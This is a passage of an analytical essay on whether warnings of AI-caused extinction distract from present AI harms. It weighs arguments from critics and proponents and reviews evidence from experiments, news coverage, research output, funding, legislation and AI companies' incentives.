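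The review is a useful catalogue of weak arguments, but the catalogue doesn't support its conclusion. One of the 81 papers proposes humanoid robots as humanity's "heirs", and several others are by sceptics. A poor literature on a risk doesn't show that the risk is small. The reputation trap that Huw Price describes would also produce a poor literature.

Bareis and colleagues admit that their databases miss part of the field. They mean critics who publish elsewhere, but a lot of AI safety work also appears outside journals. Their account of the politics is also odd, because they credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to move existential risk to the centre of US policymaking and call him a "tech accelerationist" in the same sentence.

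The scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were among the best-known warnings of 2025. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) dismisses their thesis as "a speculative hypothesis" and not "a demonstrated probability". But nobody can demonstrate the probability of an event that has never happened and could happen only once, so this standard would rule out the subject whatever the facts were.

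### Extinction is not urgent, or should not dominate

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan responded to the extinction statement on the day it appeared with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They accepted that recent progress may have made extinction more likely, but objected to the words "global priority". A priority should be urgent as well as important, they argued, and they thought most signatories believed runaway AI was some way off. They argued that signatories who feared existing systems or their immediate successors should have asked companies to shut down their data centres. They also expected that a "rogue human" using an AI system could do the same damage much sooner than a rogue AI.

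However, a risk can be urgent long before the harm arrives if the remedy takes years to prepare. Brauner and Chan (2023) make this argument in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, writing that even if AI smarter than people is two decades away, that is little time to build the international institutions to govern it. They add that nobody considers twenty years remote when discussing climate change. Some estimates have also become shorter, and Evan Hubinger's covers only the next decade. Lazar and colleagues based their argument on what signatories believed in 2023, so it weakens as more of them come to expect the danger soon.

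AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems, says it takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to letting them dominate. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, mainly criticises longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should outweigh present concerns. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result is so large that no present harm, such as a violation of somebody's rights, can match it. Müller and Spielkamp think that work on present risks and work on future risks could inform each other, but not while one side uses a method that always ranks its own concerns first.

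They also describe a slower route to disaster. Human rights violations could erode democracy, and societies without working democracies might fail to cooperate against any global threat. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They admit that confirming this bias would take empirical research.

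The objection to multiplying the harm by the number of future people is a good one against longtermists. It does not affect people who fear AI will kill the eight billion people alive today, because they can make their case without counting future generations.

### Who gets the blame?

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, object more to how existential risk is discussed than to how much attention it gets. The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on language models that they wrote with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied that the letter contained some good recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.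 In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, Gebru's research institute, they wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna later wrote that regulation needs "grounded science that investigates real harms, not glorified press releases about existential risks", as quoted by Jecker and colleagues.

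These critics seem to worry that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to blame the machine and forget the companies that built and sold it. This would be a problem even if people had unlimited attention, because regulators who blame the wrong party are unlikely to fix anything. But people who warn of extinction can also hold the companies responsible. In his resignation post, Jacob Coxon accused them of gambling with people's lives.

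### Do these effects amount to distraction?

Swoboda and colleagues put the distraction argument into premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype about AI and investment in it. Technology executives come to dominate the policy debate, where they argue for regulating themselves. Companies steer public discussion towards future risks. Political leaders aim their legislation at AI that does not exist yet.
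2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. To test the first premise, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists and whether talk of extinction causes it. Investment in generative AI did rise to 25.2 billion dollars, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives were also powerful in policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down risks. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported".

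Some of their own evidence is thin. Newsom could only veto the bill because California's legislature had passed it, so legislators had spent time on catastrophic risk whatever he thought of it. To show that companies do worry about present harms, they mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable". One apology after a public embarrassment says little about what companies would rather discuss. And a lack of evidence that extinction talk causes these effects does not show that it doesn't. The employer of their co-author Risto Uuk, the Future of Life Institute, also published the pause letter that Gebru and Bender attacked. (The article has since passed peer review. Swoboda and colleagues published it in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026.)

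The second premise treats the four effects alike, although they differ a lot. Legislators who spend time on future AI have less for present harms, which is nearly what "distraction" means. But some of the extra investment could pay for work on bias, so anyone who thinks that investment distracts people has to explain how. Swoboda and colleagues object more generally that more attention to one subject does not always mean less for another, though they concede some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning the training data, which a developer worried about extinction might consider useless.

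A bigger problem is that this reconstruction leaves out the simplest version of the argument. Mittelstadt and Wachter do not need to claim anything about investment or executives. They only need this:

1. People have limited attention for the risks of AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes up some of it.
3. Without that talk, the attention would have gone to present harms.

The first two premises are hard to deny, but the third is weak. A reader who skips an article about extinction may read about football instead. If she does read it, she may become curious about AI in general and go on to an article about biased hiring. Finding out what readers do takes experiments and data on attention, because philosophers cannot settle the question by analysing the argument.

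### Shared causes

Brauner and Chan, who helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, reply that present harms and extinction have some of the same causes. One is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably behave as intended. For instance, a health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, and the algorithm estimated need from past spending. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were.

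Another cause is pressure to deploy AI quickly, with little accountability when it fails. The Dutch tax administration used AI risk profiles to look for fraud, in the name of efficiency, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families, who fell into poverty when they had to repay large sums. Brauner and Chan propose remedies that would help with both present harms and extinction:

- public oversight of computing power and data;
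- independent audits of AI companies;
- human control over critical decisions, and no lethal autonomous weapons;
- less spending on making AI smarter and more on safety, transparency and social impacts.

Audits are their best example, because an auditor with access to a company's models can test them for both racial bias and attempts to escape human control. The health algorithm is a weaker example, because its designers could have chosen a better measure of need without any progress on controlling a superintelligence. Many AI ethics researchers would also say that the problem began with the unequal spending.

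Shared causes also do not settle whether to discuss present harms, existential risk or both. Richards and colleagues agree that work on present problems may prevent extinction, and they take this as a reason to leave extinction out of the discussion. Brauner and Chan admit that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, as with the open release of models, and somebody then has to choose between them.

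Price and Connelly describe another connection, citing a 2019 paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on bridging near-term and long-term concerns. If addictive algorithms are damaging people's mental health now, they argue, society will be worse at dealing with every later threat. They also find it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, "as though we had to stop walking to chew gum". Most people can, but a parliamentary committee with little time is less able to. Richards and colleagues point out that governments can pass only a limited number of laws a year.

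### The cost of a mistaken dismissal

Price and Connelly's main argument against Nature is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This argument does not depend on shared causes. Connelly directs the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and Price used to be its academic director, so Nature's editors had more or less called their field fearmongering.

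Price and Connelly illustrate their cost-of-error argument with two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending one patient home with a serious heart problem is far worse than wasting a test. Criminal courts accept the opposite kind of error, acquitting some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. In both cases, the severity of the worse mistake determines how much evidence people should demand. For AI, the worse mistake would be to dismiss a real risk of extinction, so Nature's editors needed very strong evidence before dismissing it. Price and Connelly do not believe that the editors, or anyone else, had such evidence.

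Their main example is the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the seals could fail in freezing weather. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the seven crew members died. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The NASA engineers questioned by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

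For AI, Price and Connelly suggest a comparison with something much safer, commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, so roughly one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. They call this rate a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

People often compare such risks by expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. By the engineers' estimate, a shuttle launch had an expected loss of 7 × 1/100 = 0.07 deaths. If AI had a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800 deaths, over 11,000 times as many. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss would be 80 million deaths.

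The comparison with aviation has some problems. The aviation figure is a risk per flight, and it is unclear what would count as a flight for AI. A risk of 1 in 10 million per year is far smaller than the same risk per chatbot conversation. The aviation figure also comes from counting accidents, and there is no comparable record for human extinction. Price and Connelly themselves say that the Challenger case was unusually clear. The engineers had designed the part they were worried about, and the launch was the next day. With AI, leading scientists disagree about whether to fear extinction, and nobody can identify a specific part that will fail.

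The case for research or discussion also depends on how much it would lower the probability, however large the expected loss. If research cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, it would save eight million lives in expectation. The complaint that the risk is too speculative is strongest on this point. Richards and colleagues could accept the 1% and still reply that nobody knows how to reduce it, whereas the way to fix a bad measure of medical need is clear.

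The rule about serious mistakes also applies to false alarms. Emergency rooms can tolerate them because a heart test is cheap. But if talk of extinction does draw attention away from present harms, a false alarm about extinction does serious harm, including to people whom an algorithm wrongly accuses of fraud. So the rule does not refute the distraction argument. To apply the rule, people first need to know how much distraction there is.

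### Would tiny risks justify attention to anything?

Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager. The French philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably does not exist, because eternal damnation would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. By that logic, everyone should devote their life to religion, and anyone who claimed that a new product might end the world could demand research funding, however implausible the claim.

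The shuttle calculation shows how serious this objection is. For the expected loss from AI to fall to that of one shuttle launch, the chance of extinction would have to be about 1 in 114 billion. Nobody could show that a risk is that small. If this were the standard, nobody could ignore any supposed threat to humanity, even an invented one.

The Pascal's wager objection is right about tiny probabilities but doesn't work against larger ones. Acting on a 5% chance of eight billion deaths is no more a Pascal's wager than buying fire insurance is. The disagreement is therefore about the probability, which neither side can measure well. Richards and colleagues call extinction extremely unlikely but give no number. AI Impacts' surveys give numbers, but these only record researchers' opinions.

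Jecker and colleagues argue that forecasts of extinction from AI have no empirical basis. They quote Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that for AI "we cannot consult actuarial statistics to assign small annual probabilities of catastrophe", as people can for asteroids. The lack of such statistics is just as much a problem for anyone who says that the probability is tiny.

Price and Connelly can exclude made-up threats by listening to experts. Anyone can invent a doomsday scenario, but it is hard to get a large share of the relevant scientists to take one seriously. AI therefore deserves some attention that made-up threats do not. How much is harder to determine, but it takes much less evidence to justify a discussion than a ban on training large models.

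Richards and colleagues point out that asteroids are a known existential risk on which governments spend relatively little, because a large strike is unlikely. But astronomers still look for dangerous asteroids, and it would be strange to ask them to stop. Richards and colleagues say that research on existential risk from AI should continue, but they oppose making that risk a global priority and raising public alarm about it. In the AAUP's terms, they object more to extramural speech than to research.

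### Present harms as the distraction

Someone who fears extinction could turn the charge around and say that talk about biased hiring programs distracts from the survival of humanity. Few people put it so bluntly, but some come close. Jecker and colleagues report that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that his view supports moving resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. They also expect longtermists to call algorithmic bias insignificant "in the big picture of things", a phrase from a paper by Nick Bostrom. (Bostrom wrote it in 2002, so he can hardly have meant chatbots.)

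Richards and colleagues write that a focus on existential risk may get in the way of dealing with known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Their own premises suggest that the converse is true. If a government can pass only so many laws a year, a law on deepfakes leaves less room for one on superintelligence, and vice versa. They could answer that work on present harms also makes later disasters less likely. But they also say that some research on extreme risks, such as how to detect manipulative behaviour in AI systems, has immediate benefits, so work on either problem can help with the other.

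Limited attention is therefore no reason to drop extinction rather than bias. Calling something a distraction implies that it matters less than something else. Critics who call extinction a distraction have to show that it matters less than present harms, perhaps because it is very improbable or because nobody can do anything about it. The same burden falls on anyone who calls bias a distraction from extinction. Without that step, a journal could use the same argument to tell its readers to stop talking about present bias because AI might kill everyone in the future.

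## Has attention to extinction displaced attention to present harms?

The distraction argument rests on a factual claim. If talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms, at least one of these should be smaller than it would have been without the talk:

- public concern about present harms;
- news coverage of them;
- money for research on them;
- the number of researchers who work on them;
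- the number or strength of the laws against them.

Present harms can receive a smaller share of attention while receiving more attention in total. Suppose newspapers give 100 units of attention to the risks of AI, and 90 of them go to present harms. Then interest in AI grows, the total rises to 150 units, and the share for present harms falls to 70%. Present harms now get 105 units, 15 more than before. A critic would be right that their share has shrunk, and someone who fears extinction would be right that they get more attention than before. The amount would have fallen only if the share had dropped below 60%.

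Even the amount of attention to present harms doesn't show whether the extinction debate displaced any, because that depends on why the total grew. If the debate brought in the extra 50 units, present harms would otherwise have stayed at 90, so the debate increased attention to them by 15. If ChatGPT brought in the extra units, and 90% of the 150 would otherwise have gone to present harms, they would have received 135, so the debate reduced attention to them by 30. The before-and-after figures are the same in both cases. Researchers can distinguish the two with an experiment, at least on a small scale, because they decide at random who reads about extinction.

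### What people think after reading about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run online between February and June 2024. Each had different participants, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. (ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in the tone.)

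Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked participants separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions.

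Reading the extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument holds for individual readers, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings among people who read about extinction. The number in brackets is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines did nothing, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

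| Rating of present harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| likelihood within ten years, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| impact if they happen, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one of those is statistically significant. The seventh, a decrease, is the largest change in the table and missed the usual threshold for significance by 0.001. A decrease is plausible, since a biased hiring program may seem like a small problem to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But when Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question in their larger third experiment, the rating rose slightly, so the decrease may have been due to chance. They write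 that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, a more cautious claim than the one in their title.

Participants rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both about the same, which is strange if one is a catastrophe for all of humanity. Perhaps people give anything bad a high rating on such a scale.

A rating scale also doesn't make participants choose between risks. They can give both bias and extinction an 8, while newspaper editors have limited space on the front page. The first two experiments included a ranking task, which would be a stricter test, but Hoes and Gilardi base their verdict on the ratings. To measure what readers lose when a story about extinction replaces one about bias, a study would have to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms, rather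 than with people who read nothing.

The biggest limitation is that participants were members of the public who answered right after reading five headlines, so the experiments cannot show what a year of such headlines does, or how editors, legislators and funders set their agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, makes a similar point, contrasting the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Both could be right, because the public may keep worrying about bias while ministers hold summits about extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself claims only that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically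 occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems.

Arvind Narayanan had joined Lazar and Howard in arguing against making extinction a global priority. He called the paper on the experiments a good opportunity to admit that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He added that distraction could also happen among the groups that lobby governments, but he doesn't think it has. He thinks the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, even though they generally don't want to work together.

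### An early review of the evidence

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald complained that people kept asserting or denying the distraction claim but that nobody seemed to have looked at the evidence. He then examined five kinds of evidence: policies, search interest, the followers of AI ethics advocates, funding, and the parallel with environmentalism. He works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics.

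Grunewald's best evidence on policy was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses even though it came five months after the extinction statement. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called the order "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later is evidence for the other side, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. Grunewald gives the summit less weight because an international meeting has reason to concentrate on global dangers and the organisers said other bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

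He also used Google data to estimate how interest in existential risk affects searches for 14 other topics, people and organisations. For most of them, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise with interest in extinction, and searches for copyright seemed to fall. His figures also show a small fall for "AI ethics", which he doesn't discuss. The calculation assumes that only general interest in AI influences both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is not true. For instance, if Bender criticised the extinction statement on television, viewers might look up both her and the statement.

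AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers faster during the burst of publicity about extinction in spring 2023. This is also weak evidence, because some of the new followers may have been interested in attacks on the extinction warnings rather than in present harms such as biased algorithms.

Grunewald disputes a comparison with environmentalism that his own side makes. People who worry about extinction sometimes point out that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing. Grunewald thinks this is because hardly any environmentalists care only about present harms, and that the few exceptions do complain about climate change taking all the attention. He concludes that whether one cause distracts from another depends on the details of each case.

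He considers each kind of evidence weak alone but fairly convincing in combination. That is a little generous, because the different kinds share a flaw. Most of his data covers the same months of 2023, when ChatGPT was drawing attention to everything connected with AI. Still, the evidence suggests that the worst fears of that summer were exaggerated, since neither funding nor interest dried up.

### News coverage

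News coverage of AI grew so much after the release of ChatGPT that coverage of present harms very probably grew too, even if its share fell. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) analysed a sample of news articles in which the monthly average rose from 132 before the release to 842 after it. The number of articles on present harms would have fallen only if their share of all AI articles had dropped drastically, for instance from 30% to under 5%.

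Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, examined 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Of these, 31 focused on short-term risks and 11 on long-term risks, meaning hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. The other 32 did not argue about risk. Discussion of both kinds of risk increased after ChatGPT appeared, with a larger increase for short-term risks.

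If coverage of extinction were displacing coverage of present harms, one would expect the opposite. But the sample has only 74 articles, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the 11 on long-term risks. Politicians and charities wrote none of those 11. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written an opinion piece in the sample whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", and her colleagues classified it.

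Extinction doesn't dominate the news in other countries either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* compares the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and socioeconomic and environmental risks get the most coverage overall. Priorities differ between countries, and in the United States also between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. In a wider sample of 27 countries, existential risks came fifth out of six categories, just ahead of environmental ones. (The two rankings disagree about environmental risks partly because the smaller comparison puts them in one category with socioeconomic risks.)

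Rankings like these don't show what editors would have printed if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would follow the same newspapers for several years and sort every article by the harm it discusses. It would also have to include September 2026, almost three years after the Swedish sample ends, when Jacob Coxon's resignation brought the extinction debate a much larger audience.

### Papers and researchers

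There are nearly as many research papers on AI safety as on AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and classed 2,959 as pure ethics, 2,874 as pure safety and 609 as a mixture. More people write about safety, with 9,634 authors against 7,264 for ethics, but most of them appear on only one paper. Among authors with at least two papers, 1,233 wrote only about safety and 1,003 only about ethics.

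Ethics and safety together make up about 6% of the papers, so a student who chooses safety might otherwise have worked not on ethics but on making models faster, like much of the rest of the field. Most safety papers are not about extinction, so even if safety had grown at the expense of ethics, talk of extinction need not be the cause.

These totals combine six years, so they cannot show whether one field grew while the other shrank. Finding out whether researchers move from ethics to safety would require following individual careers or asking doctoral students what they would have studied instead. There is no good data on this.

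Roytburg and Miller also left out citation links between the two fields because a citation is a noisy sign of influence (people cite papers to attack them too). They used co-authorship instead, measuring how many steps it takes to get from one researcher to another through shared papers. Within five steps, they could connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. The fields are therefore further apart than chance would make them, though not enormously. This distance doesn't measure whether either field is losing readers to the other.

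### Research money

Funding is the measure many critics care about most, but it has the worst data. Grunewald's list of grants provides some. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years, and in August 2023 it gave another $1.33 million for three years, nearly four times as much per year. It also gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms, but they didn't say by when they would give it.

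This makes it unlikely that funders abandoned AI ethics as soon as extinction risk made the news. But Grunewald looked at only three organisations and two foundations, and he notes that grant decisions can take months, so funding in 2023 may reflect priorities set in 2022. His list also cannot include groups that sought funding and didn't get it.

A proper answer would need yearly funding totals from governments, foundations and companies, sorted by the harm each grant addresses. No such series seems to exist. Even with one, researchers would have to work out where the money for extinction research would otherwise have gone. A government agency with a fixed budget for AI research might have spent the money on studying bias, but a donor who came to the subject through effective altruism might have given it to a charity that distributes mosquito nets.

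### Laws

The data on laws is much better, and most of it shows legislators addressing present harms. American states passed 144 AI laws in 2025, up from 99 the year before, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. Of these, 67 (46%) restrict deepfakes. Only two, in California and New York, are safety laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

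The two safety laws make up 1.4% of the 144, but the share depends on which laws are counted. Only 28 of the 144 laws in MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* impose specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Measured against those 28, the two safety laws come to 7%. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 state laws for all three years from 2023 to 2025, because it includes only those that affect private developers and deployers.

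State bills show a similar pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) classifies 5.4% of bills under "AI safety" and 2.9% under frontier models, compared with 11.7% under automated decisions and other high-risk uses, 9.6% under employment and 8.8% under health. These percentages cover the 210 bills aimed at industry that the organisation tracked, according to its *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025).

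At the federal level, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, proposals and executive orders. They recorded which of 24 risks each document mentions, and whether it also sets out detailed measures against them. These are some of the results:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
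|---|---|---|
| security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

People who worry about the environment or working conditions can reasonably complain about how little attention the table shows for these topics. But AI systems with their own goals, the classic route to extinction, get about as little attention, so that topic can hardly have displaced them. "Dangerous capabilities" is a harder case. The category covers abilities that could cause mass harm, such as developing weapons, whether a person or the system itself misuses them. It gets more attention than discrimination, and a critic could fairly attribute some of those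 123 documents to the extinction debate.

The table has no dates, so it cannot show whether attention to discrimination declined after 2023. A language model classified the texts, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Subdomain*, which uses the same classifications, warns that the model tends to overstate coverage when a text uses governance vocabulary. Hung and colleagues also give a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order.

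A count of laws leaves out the time legislators spend on bills that fail, such as the California bill on catastrophic risks that Gavin Newsom vetoed. If committees spent that time on extinction instead of biased hiring, that would also be displacement. Researchers could measure this from hearing schedules and transcripts, but there is no good data yet.

State legislators have continued to pass AI laws in 2026, even though the Trump administration and some members of Congress are trying to stop them. They had passed 109 by 1 July, slightly fewer than by the same date in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Broad bills covering many uses of AI have become rarer, according to the IAPP's *Five Trends in the New State AI Legislative Session* (2026), and legislators prefer separate bills for particular harms, for example in health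 care or employment. Twenty states have passed laws on AI in health care this year. Seven of them regulate consumer chatbots, and many of those laws include mental health protections for users.

Efforts to address AI's present harms have also suffered a clear defeat. In 2026, Colorado's legislators greatly reduced what the state's sweeping law against discrimination by AI systems requires of developers and deployers, and added broad exemptions, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). This would count as displacement only if they weakened the law because extinction had taken up their attention. The changes themselves suggest a simpler explanation, that companies found the law too much trouble to comply with.

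## Does talk of extinction serve the AI companies?

Companies gained from the changes to Colorado's law. Some critics think they also gain from warnings of extinction, which would explain why people who sell AI keep saying it might kill everyone. After the 2023 statement, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, asked in Undark why Dr. Frankenstein was "holding the pitchfork".

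Critics suggest four ways in which the warnings could help the companies that issue them:

- They advertise the power of the product.
- They move responsibility from what companies do now to what machines might do later.
- They let executives lead the debate about policy.
- They produce rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

It is hard to believe all four claims about the same company. Warnings that keep regulators away can't easily also bring in rules that crush small competitors. A company could want few rules for its current products and strict licensing for future ones, but then its lobbying should show both aims.

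### Companies that dismiss the warnings

If such warnings were good for business in general, most AI companies would issue them, but many play them down. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, said that current problems deserve full attention. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, told the Guardian in October 2023 that existential risk was a distraction in public policy. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it "intellectually dishonest" of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to warn of dangerous AI while building it, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

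These companies had their own reasons to play down the danger. Meta let anyone download its models, and a law against releasing powerful models openly would have ended that. Cohere's customers presumably prefer to hear that the product is safe. Some big investors also dislike the kind of regulation that warnings make more likely. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a study of exaggerated claims about future AI, counts Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel among the opponents or sceptics of regulation.

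*Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of what the world's 1,000 largest companies say about AI, estimates that 62% publicly acknowledge no AI risks. The rest mainly acknowledge risks of discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud. Most of these companies use AI rather than build it, so the review is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Do the warnings advertise the product?

"Doomsaying is great marketing," Calo writes, because a business that thinks AI is powerful enough to end humanity will worry about being left behind if it doesn't buy it. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* makes the same accusation against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. OpenAI had also withheld a language model, GPT-2, in 2019, when Amodei was its research director. The Blaze's *America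 doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) cites this as a warning that came to nothing. But OpenAI's stated worries were fake news, impersonation and spam rather than extinction, and it published the full model later that year.

If the warnings work as advertising, customers or investors should respond to them. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is a rough test. In September, Amodei publicly called for slower AI development. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported speculation that the banks handling the sale might lower the price or postpone it. The listing went ahead, and Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, puts the valuation at roughly $1.5 trillion. That is below the $2 trillion some had expected, but share prices move for many reasons. On 30 November Amodei announced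 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, and the shares rose 5% that day, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian report that cites CNBC. Investors were evidently not frightened off, but one day's trading can't show that talk of extinction attracts them.

Amodei himself provides better evidence of a commercial benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, so a reputation for caution is worth a lot of money. He describes practices rather than warnings, but the warnings presumably help build the reputation.

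Wilcox also reports that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. This suggests that somebody wanted publicity for his warning, but it doesn't show that Anthropic did. A company about to sell shares would be unlikely to commission a post accusing it of gambling with people's lives.

A company can also advertise how powerful its AI is without mentioning extinction. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) opens with the prediction that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Such a prediction impresses investors just as much and gives legislators no reason to intervene.

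### Do they deflect responsibility?

Tobias Osborne, a professor of theoretical physics in Hannover, argued in an essay in January 2026 that fear of an AI apocalypse helps companies escape accountability for what they do now. He told Business Insider that firms which present themselves as guardians of civilisation "are treated like national-security actors rather than product vendors". In his view, governments then defer to them, tolerate their secrecy and subsidise them, while ordinary product liability weakens. The harms he considers neglected include badly paid data labelling, the copying of artists' work and psychological harm from chatbots. He wants governments to apply existing liability law to these harms.

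Calo gives a simpler reason. Fixing bias or reducing energy use is expensive for a company, but he expected action on extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which asked for more research whenever scientists found that smoking was harmful. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives drew attention to future risks because laws on present ones, such as the European Union's AI Act, threatened their profits. He points out that none of the executives who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause stopped work. (Elon Musk, the best known of them, had founded his own AI company that same month.) Kayser-Bril considers a secret plan unlikely and thinks executives simply noticed that talking about future risks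 worked.

The comparison with tobacco also weakens his argument. Companies usually play down the dangers of their products because admitting them invites lawsuits and regulation. He notes that even the nuclear industry never advertised its own catastrophes. If AI executives behave so differently from executives in every other industry, one possible explanation is that some of them believe their own warnings.

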